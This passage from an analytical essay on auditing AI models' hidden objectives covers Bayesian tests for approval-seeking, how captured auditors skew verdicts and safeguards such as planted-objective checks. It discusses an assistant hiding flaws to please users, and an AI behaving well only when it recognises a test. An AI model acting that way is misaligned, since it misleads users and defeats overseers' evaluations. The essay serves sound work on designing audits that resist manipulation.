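Acting on the most probable explanation as if it were known is also a mistake. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, tested a similar practice in simulations of interest-rate policy. In at least 95% of the simulated cases, policymakers who treated their best estimates as the truth did worse than those who allowed for uncertainty. Their median expected regret was about three times as high in one policy setting and almost eight times as high in another. The size of the difference may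 not carry over to audits, but a regulator would make the same mistake by seeing 34.5% for approval-seeking under the 5% prior and proceeding as though the assistant certainly had a harmless habit.

### Choosing the next test

Ordering more tests is often the best response, provided the tests can distinguish between the competing assumptions. When people disagree because they have different models of the world, *Why Conclusions Diverge from the Same Observations* (Takahashi, 2026) recommends looking for an observation on which those models make clearly different predictions.

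For the assistant, the auditor could recruit users who show it a rival's sound business plan and plainly hope to hear that it is bad. An approval-seeker should criticise the plan to please them, while a habit of praise should produce praise. Suppose the trained copies criticise it 70% and 10% of the time. The next table shows the range of posteriors after ten more trials, if the assistant behaves as each explanation predicts on average:

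| Users in the next ten trials | Range if it is seeking approval | Range if it has a habit of praise |
|---|---|---|
| Hoping for praise | 9% to 71% | 9% to 71% |
| Asking for blunt criticism | 24% to 89% | 2% to 35% |
| Hoping to hear that a sound plan is bad | Above 99.9% | Below 0.1% |

More trials with users hoping for praise would be wasted. Ten trials with the rival's plan would probably settle the question. If the assistant criticised the plan in four of them, the range would still be 25% to 89%, but that result has less than a 4% chance under either explanation.

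Before approving a delay, a decision-maker should ask the auditor for a test on which the remaining objectives predict different results. If the auditor can't name one, waiting for more of the same evidence will only postpone the choice. One option then is a limited release with close monitoring, since real users may create situations that the auditor can't stage. Kitagawa and Martinalli note that a policy can itself produce information for later decisions. A limited release makes sense for an assistant suspected of flattery, because the developer can withdraw it, but it makes much less sense for a system whose first serious failure might be irreversible.

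## How could a captured auditor exploit the choice of assumptions, and what limits this?

A captured auditor has an interest, usually financial, in reaching a particular verdict. The auditor may have a reason to clear a model because the client wants to release it, or to find fault because the auditor sells fixes or has a reputation that depends on dramatic discoveries. The auditor doesn't need to falsify data to reach that verdict, because an audit of objectives leaves so many assumptions to the auditor's judgement.

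### Moves that need no false data

Suppose two captured auditors receive the 40 replies from the business-plan audit, where priors of 1% to 20% for approval-seeking led to posteriors of 9.2% to 71.4%. One wants to conclude that the assistant doesn't seek approval, and the other wants to conclude that it does.

| Move | To clear the assistant | To convict it |
|---|---|---|
| Omit something | Ignore what each user asked for: 3.4% to 46.7% | Leave "habit of praise" off the list of objectives: above 99.9% |
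| Pick a convenient behavioural model | Assume a habit hides the flaw from 21% of users who ask for criticism: 2.4% to 37.5% | Assume 39%: 42% to 95% |
| Narrow the prior class | Allow priors of 1% to 5%: 9.2% to 34.5% | Allow priors of 10% to 20%: 52.6% to 71.4% |
| Widen the prior class | Allow priors of 0.01% to 99%: 0.1% to 99.9% | The same |

Both the 21% and the 39% are within the sampling error of 100 runs of the copy trained to have a habit of praise. An auditor could train several such copies and report only the one that gives the result they want.

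The break-even prior in this audit was 9.1%. An auditor could clear the assistant by considering only priors below that value, or convict it by considering only priors above it, and could truthfully call either verdict robust within the stated class of priors.

Widening the class of assumptions makes an inconclusive audit more likely, which helps whoever benefits from the default outcome. An inconclusive audit allows a release if the developer may go ahead unless an audit finds a problem, but blocks it if a regulator has to approve the release first.

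Several small choices, each of which can be defended separately, can together change an auditor's conclusion. Given the same 40 replies, an auditor who ignores the users' requests, assumes a rate of 20% for the habit and starts from a prior of 1% will report a 1.5% probability of approval-seeking. An auditor who records the requests, assumes a rate of 39% and starts from a prior of 20% will report 95%.

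Auditors can also choose tests that suit the conclusion they want. A thousand more trials with users hoping for praise would make the audit look thorough without helping to tell the two explanations apart. An auditor who wants to find fault can try a hundred set-ups and report only the one that produced bad behaviour.

### A limit on persuasion

The auditor still has to convince whoever reads the report. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, analyse persuaders who cannot change the data but can propose a "model" for interpreting it, which states how probable the data would be under each possible truth. In their theory, readers have a prior and a model of their own, and they switch to the persuader's model only if it makes the observed data at least as probable overall as theirs does.

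This rule limits how far a belief can rise. If the reader adopts the persuader's model, Bayes' rule gives:

posterior = prior × (probability of the data if the claim is true) / (overall probability of the data)

Both probabilities on the right come from the persuader's model. The first can't exceed 1. The second can't be lower than the probability the reader's own model gives the data, or the reader would reject the proposal. Therefore:

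posterior ≤ prior / (probability of the data under the reader's own model)

With a prior of 0.3 and a data probability of 0.5, the limit is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. A persuader can reach it by arguing that the data were certain to occur if the claim is true and had a probability of 2/7 if it is false. The overall probability of the data is then 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.5, which is just enough for the reader to accept the argument.

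Schwartzstein and Sunderam illustrate this with an investor called Pat, who believes that 20% of actively managed funds are good. He thinks good funds have high returns 75% of the time and bad funds 25% of the time, so he expects high returns from 35% of funds. He puts the chance that a fund with high returns is good at 43%, below the 50% he needs to invest.

A broker might tell Pat that only good funds ever have high returns. Pat won't accept this, because it gives the returns he saw a probability of only 20%, compared with 35% under his own assumptions. The broker does better by saying that good funds always have high returns and bad ones have them about 19% of the time. That matches Pat's 35% and raises his belief that the fund is good to 0.2/0.35 = 57%, so he invests. If Pat had thought that only 10% of funds were good, no story he would accept could have raised that belief above 33%.

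**The limit does little to stop a captured auditor from wrongly clearing an assistant.** It also applies to the claim that the assistant is not seeking approval, but in the first example that claim has a prior of 0.7, and 0.7/0.5 is more than 1, so the limit has no effect. A captured auditor could lower the reader's belief in approval-seeking from 30% to zero by arguing that an approval-seeker would never have behaved this way. The limit matters only when a claim's prior is lower than the probability of the data. If bad objectives are rare, the limit makes it hard to attribute one to an innocent assistant but does nothing to stop an auditor from dismissing one that is real.

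### Why longer records give a persuader more room

The probability of an exact record falls as the record gets longer, which weakens the limit. Take a reader who gives approval-seeking a 10% prior and thinks that an approval-seeker hides a flaw 60% of the time and a helpful assistant 10% of the time:

| Replies in order | Reader's own posterior | Highest belief an accusing auditor could produce |
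|---|---|---|
| Hid the flaw | 40% | 67% |
| Hid it, then admitted one | 23% | 95% |
| Hid it, then admitted two | 12% | 100% |

The two admissions are evidence of innocence, but they also give the accuser more freedom to fit an explanation to the evidence. The accuser could argue that an approval-seeking AI would flatter the first user and then become careful once it suspected a test. This explanation fits better than the reader's own model because it predicts the exact sequence.

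This calculation assumes a reader who will consider any story. Schwartzstein and Sunderam acknowledge that this is unrealistic, and a sensible regulator would reject many such stories. Looking only at how many of the three replies hid a flaw also helps, lowering the limit from 100% to 40%. But this works only for short records. In the full audit, even the counts of hidden flaws (11 of 20 and 2 of 20) had a probability of at most 4.6% under any listed objective, which is too low to restrict an accusation with a prior of 5% or more.

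Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that extra data restrict a persuader if the reader will accept only the correct interpretation of them. Extra data that are open to interpretation give the persuader more room. For instance, if an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded, someone who started with no view about the success rate and assumed that it never changed would give the next company a 57% chance. A persuader can raise this to 80% by arguing that only the last three companies count. The reader adopts that story because it makes the record five times as probable (8.3% instead of 1.7%).

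A developer could make the same argument about a model that failed two tests, was retrained, and then passed three. The retraining may have worked, but the good fit is weaker evidence than it looks because the developer chose where to divide the record after seeing the results.

All these limits assume that the persuader can't choose the reader's prior. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that a persuader who can propose both the prior and the interpretation can produce any belief in a reader willing to consider them. An auditor who writes both parts of the report for a regulator with no view of its own is in that position.

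### Would a rival auditor help?

Letting a critic's auditor argue against the developer's is a possible remedy, but in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, this tends to cancel out the evidence instead of revealing the truth. Either side can argue that the record was bound to look this way whatever the assistant's objective. No other explanation can fit the data better than one that makes them certain, and a reader who accepts it returns to what they believed before seeing the record. Under this theory, when the prosecution and defence in a trial compete to explain ambiguous evidence, the jury reaches the same decision it would have reached without that evidence.

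People seem to respond to explanations roughly as the theory predicts. In *Narrative Persuasion*, Barron and Fries (2024) showed investors ten years of a company's successes and failures. The investors knew that the chief executive had changed once, and had to estimate the chance of success under the current one. Advisers sent them explanations of the record. Some advisers earned more if the investor's estimate was high, some if it was low, and some if it was accurate.

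The explanations moved investors' estimates even when investors knew that the adviser had seen only the same public record. Explanations that fitted the record better were more persuasive, and advisers adjusted theirs to fit, for example by moving the date when the chief executive changed. When investors were asked to choose between the true process and an adviser's version, they chose the adviser's version 49% of the time.

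Barron and Fries also tested three protections: disclosing the adviser's incentives, a nudge, and giving investors some private information. None of them brought the average investor closer to the truth. That is discouraging for audit rules that rely on disclosing conflicts of interest, although a regulator with its own technical staff may be harder to mislead than the experiment's participants.

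Advisers made less biased claims when they faced a rival explanation that fitted the record well. A second auditor may therefore restrain the first, but only if the honest account fits the record well, and with noisy data it often fits worse than an explanation devised after seeing the data.

### Designing a test that sceptics can accept

An honest auditor also has to persuade people with different priors. Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Experimenters*, model an experimenter who wants to make a good decision and also to satisfy a sceptical audience. The experimenter chooses the design with the highest value of:

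λ × (expected result under the experimenter's own prior) + (1 − λ) × (expected result under the audience's least favourable prior)

Here λ is the weight the experimenter gives their own opinion. This is the contamination class that robust Bayesians use, with 1 − λ in place of ε.

An experimenter who cares only about their own opinion has no reason to randomise. *Decision Theoretic Approaches to Experiment Design and External Validity* (Banerjee, Chassang and Snowberg, 2016) gives the example of a school superintendent who believes that only family background affects how well a child does. She can send one child to a private school and one to a state school, and she learns most by sending a poor child to the private school and a privileged child to the state school. If the poor child does better, she'll have to change her mind. But a colleague who thinks that state schools harm privileged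 children could explain the same result differently.

With enough participants, random assignment satisfies everyone reasonably well. If an experimenter randomly assigns half of N participants to each group and then picks the option that did better, the expected loss compared with the best decision is at most √(1/N) under every prior. This limit is 16 percentage points of success rate for 40 participants and 5 points for 400. Any fixed assignment loses more than (1 − λ) × ξ, where ξ measures how much remains unknown under the audience's least favourable prior, even after a perfect look at the sampled cases. If λ is 0.5 and ξ is 1/8, a fixed assignment loses more than 6.25 points, so randomising is certain to be better with more than 256 participants.

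The business-plan audit has a similar weakness. A captured auditor who wants to clear the assistant could give hopeful users the plans with the most glaring flaws, which almost any assistant would mention. One who wants to convict it could give them the plans with the subtlest flaws. Assigning plans to users at random prevents this.

An auditor might also draw lots repeatedly and keep the assignment they like best. Banerjee and colleagues prove that with K draws and N participants, the expected loss is at most 2 × √(ln K / N), whatever the reason for preferring one assignment. With 1,000 participants and 100 draws, this limit is about 14 points, compared with 3 for a single draw. They recommend at most 100 draws, or N if that is smaller. An auditor could generate 100 random assignments and let the developer choose one, which might make the developer more willing to accept the test.

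These guarantees hold only before anyone sees the assignment. Banerjee and colleagues cite work by Kasy in which randomising has no value because the sceptic chooses an objection after the draw. The audience therefore needs to approve the design in advance. Random assignment also can't separate two objectives that predict the same replies, and it doesn't change the list of objectives or their priors.

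### Do experts lean towards whoever hires them?

The best evidence comes from courts. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from their case files. The researchers led some of these experts to believe they were working for the prosecution and others to believe they were working for the defence. All the experts scored the offenders' risk with the same two standard instruments.

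Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference between the groups was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would then score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time. The experiment itself created the two sides, so the experts' earlier loyalties are unlikely to explain the gap.

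The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* reports that not every expert showed the bias, and that Murrie believes most people in the field try to be objective. An auditor could therefore be captured without knowing it. The researchers later sent participants their scores so they could compare themselves with others, but Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that this didn't remove their blind spots.

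To turn a risk score into a probability of reoffending, an evaluator has to pick a comparison group, which resembles choosing a prior. *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases* (Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 109 evaluators and found that this choice varied with the side they usually worked for. Defence evaluators were more likely to favour the five-year reoffending rates of routine offenders, while prosecution evaluators were more likely to favour the ten-year rates of a high-risk group. Defence evaluators were also more likely to emphasise uncertainty, for instance by reporting confidence intervals.

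An AI auditor can likewise base a prior on "all models from this developer" or on "models that have failed an earlier test." The survey can't show that being hired caused the difference, because evaluators may choose the side that suits their views.

Stricter scoring rules seem to help. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, note that the effect in Murrie and colleagues' experiment was clearer on the less standardised of the two instruments. Their own experiment tested whether structured reasoning would also help. They asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to assess the credibility of an allegation of child abuse, after telling each one that the defence, the prosecution side or the court had hired them. Half used a method from intelligence analysis, in which the analyst marks in a table how well each piece of evidence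 fits each hypothesis.

The final credibility ratings didn't differ significantly between the sides. But participants working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the allegation than those working for the prosecution did, and the table of hypotheses made no significant difference. The stakes were low, and the researchers recruited fewer people than they had planned, so they could have missed small effects. Still, the result gives little reason to think a captured auditor would become impartial by filling in a table of objectives and evidence.

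### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In court, each side can hire its own expert, but most auditors work for the organisation they audit. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants hired and paid their own pollution auditors. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, plants often paid less for an audit than the required measurements would have cost.

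Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator on all 473 eligible plants in two regions. They randomly chose half the plants for a reform with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements.
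- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate those checks showed them to be.

In the other plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Under the reform, auditors were 80% less likely to file such a report, a fall of 23 percentage points. Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time, and when Duflo and colleagues compared each auditor's reports across the groups, they found that the same people reported more truthfully under the reform's incentives.

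The plants also responded, cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The largest cuts came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

Because every plant in the reformed group got all four parts, we can't tell from the experiment which part worked. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy payments in the second year had an effect of their own. Copying only the central pool, or only the random assignment, might therefore not produce a similar result.

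Another weakness in the comparison with AI is that Gujarat's auditors falsified facts that engineers could check by measuring a chimney's pollution again. Nobody can measure a commercial model's true objective, and repeating an audit's measurements wouldn't expose an auditor who reached the desired verdict through defensible assumptions.

### Matching safeguards to moves

No single safeguard blocks every move. The combination proposed below is based on the evidence above, but nobody has tested it on audits of AI objectives.

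| Move | Safeguard | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow or widen the prior class | An outside panel sets the class | The person who appoints the panel may favour a verdict |
| Pick a convenient behavioural model | The auditor registers one model before testing | The registered model may be wrong |
| Choose convenient test cases | Random assignment | The auditor may still write the cases |
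| Omit a feature or an objective | Re-audits with planted objectives | They cover only objectives that someone thought to plant |
| Make any of these choices to please a client | Pooled pay and assigned auditors | Other loyalties remain |

To guard against a captured auditor, an outside panel should set both ends of the class of priors before testing begins and give a written reason for each, so that the auditor can neither narrow nor widen the class. The panel can use structured elicitation to choose the priors. Readers should also compare the class with the break-even prior. A class of 1% to 9% would look suspicious if the break-even prior were 9.1%, particularly if someone chose the class after the results came in.

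**Registration before testing.** Registration stops an auditor from writing a story to fit the results, but only if the auditor registers a single interpretation. Aina, in *Tailored Stories*, studies persuaders who have to propose their models before they know the data and may propose several. This can still leave a lot of room. Suppose a reader gives approval-seeking a 10% prior, and the auditor registers two models before testing one reply:

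- Helpful assistants always hide flaws, and approval-seekers never do.
- Approval-seekers always hide flaws, and helpful assistants never do.

The first model gives a 90% probability that the assistant will hide the flaw, and clears the assistant if it does. The second gives a 90% probability that the assistant will admit the flaw, and clears it in that case. The reader's own model gives these results probabilities of 15% and 85%, so a reader who always adopts the best-fitting model will clear the assistant either way. Nobody would believe the first model if it were stated this plainly, but something similar could go unnoticed in a long technical plan with many optional analyses.

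Auditors can also commit too firmly to a registered plan. Banerjee and colleagues describe a study of polio vaccinators in Pakistan in which the researchers felt bound by a model of behaviour they had registered, which the data then contradicted. Banerjee and colleagues recommend that researchers be able to add questions during a study, as long as they label these separately from the original ones. They also point out that if researchers publish all the data, a reader with enough time and skill can rerun the analysis and doesn't need a registered plan. Plans mainly protect readers who can't do that, probably including most people who rely on an audit.

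Developers could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign auditors from an approved list. This would stop a developer from dropping an auditor over an unwelcome verdict. It would work less well in AI than in Gujarat, because a few large developers would supply most of the money and there are few qualified auditors. An auditor who hopes for a job with the developer would still have a reason to be lenient.

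Payments for accuracy also need to shrink both when auditors miss a hidden objective and when they report one that doesn't exist. If auditors lost money only for misses, they would have a reason to report a hidden objective in every audit.

The closest equivalent to Gujarat's surprise checks would be to give auditors some models whose objectives researchers already know, including both clean models and models with planted objectives. The auditor shouldn't be able to tell these from the real assignment. Otherwise a captured auditor could audit the known models honestly and the client's leniently, much as an AI might behave well only when it recognises a test.

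One failure would prove very little. In *AuditBench*, the automated auditor found the planted behaviour in 58% of runs with its best tool. Suppose an honest auditor would find 58% of planted objectives and a lenient one 20%. An auditor who finds two out of ten has produced a result about 20 times as probable from the lenient auditor:

(0.20/0.58)² × (0.80/0.42)⁸ ≈ 21

These checks would also reveal some bad assumptions. If a behavioural model repeatedly leads the auditor to clear AIs that were trained to flatter, it is probably too lenient. The checks wouldn't show whether the auditor's priors were right, because the researchers decide how many of the test AIs have a planted objective.

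**Auditors that are themselves AI systems.** Developers increasingly use AI systems to audit other AI systems, and these can have shared blind spots without any money changing hands. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a standard formula for this. If the audited system and the auditor each miss a share p of faults, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then:

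share of faults that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two auditors each miss 30% of faults, both miss the same fault 9% of the time if their errors are independent, 19.5% if the correlation is 0.5, and 30% if it is 1. Adding auditors of the same kind helps only up to a point. At a correlation of 0.5, any number of them is worth less than two independent opinions. This is a reason to be cautious about arrangements like Anthropic's use of Claude Opus 4.5 to score its successor's training environments.

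### Audit arrangements in late 2026

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an auditor's independence from 0 to 3 according to who controls and pays them. Self-review gets 0, a second team in the same company gets 1, and a separate organisation paid by the company gets 2. An auditor gets 3 only if someone other than the company appoints and pays them and they have enforceable rights of access. Ghanem and Al-Bander also grade how little technology the auditor shares with the audited system and how well the evidence resists tampering, and the audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. They add that a badly designed audit with a high grade still produces only "well-attested irrelevance".

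In the most detailed plan for the industry, Brundage and colleagues recommend several of the safeguards above. Lead auditors would hold no shares in the company they audit, payment would not depend on the result, and auditors would register their protocols in advance. The plan has four levels of assurance, and auditors must be paid by someone other than the audited company only starting at the third level, which Brundage and colleagues consider not yet feasible. They still wanted progress on alternatives to company payment by the end of 2026. At the first level, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors largely take the company's statements at face value.

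Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to choose their own metrics and success criteria. This protects an honest auditor from a developer who wants a narrow test, but it also gives a captured auditor more choices to exploit. They partly offset this risk by asking for predefined criteria for sufficient evidence and an oversight body that can inspect the audits.

Existing arrangements give auditors more access than before but only partly address capture. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it would give six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company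 within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These terms make it harder for a developer to suppress an unwelcome verdict, but they do less to stop it from influencing the assumptions behind the verdict. An agreed scope can leave out a feature or a test before the work starts, and close daily contact might lead assessors to adopt the developer's view of which objectives are plausible. But assessors with deep access can also examine training data and internal activations, which may help them distinguish objectives that they couldn't tell apart from behaviour alone.

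The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, is weaker on independence. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. If the companies also choose and pay the auditors, the arrangement will resemble Gujarat's before the reform, and the auditors would score at most a 2 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

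None of the terms described here specifies who chooses the prior over a model's objectives or how wide the prior class should be. Brundage and colleagues come closest by calling for registered protocols and predefined criteria, but an auditor could follow these exactly and still choose a convenient prior. Some contracts may go further, but developers and auditors usually keep their terms confidential. The standards would close part of this gap if they required every report to state who set the prior class, when they set it and who paid them.
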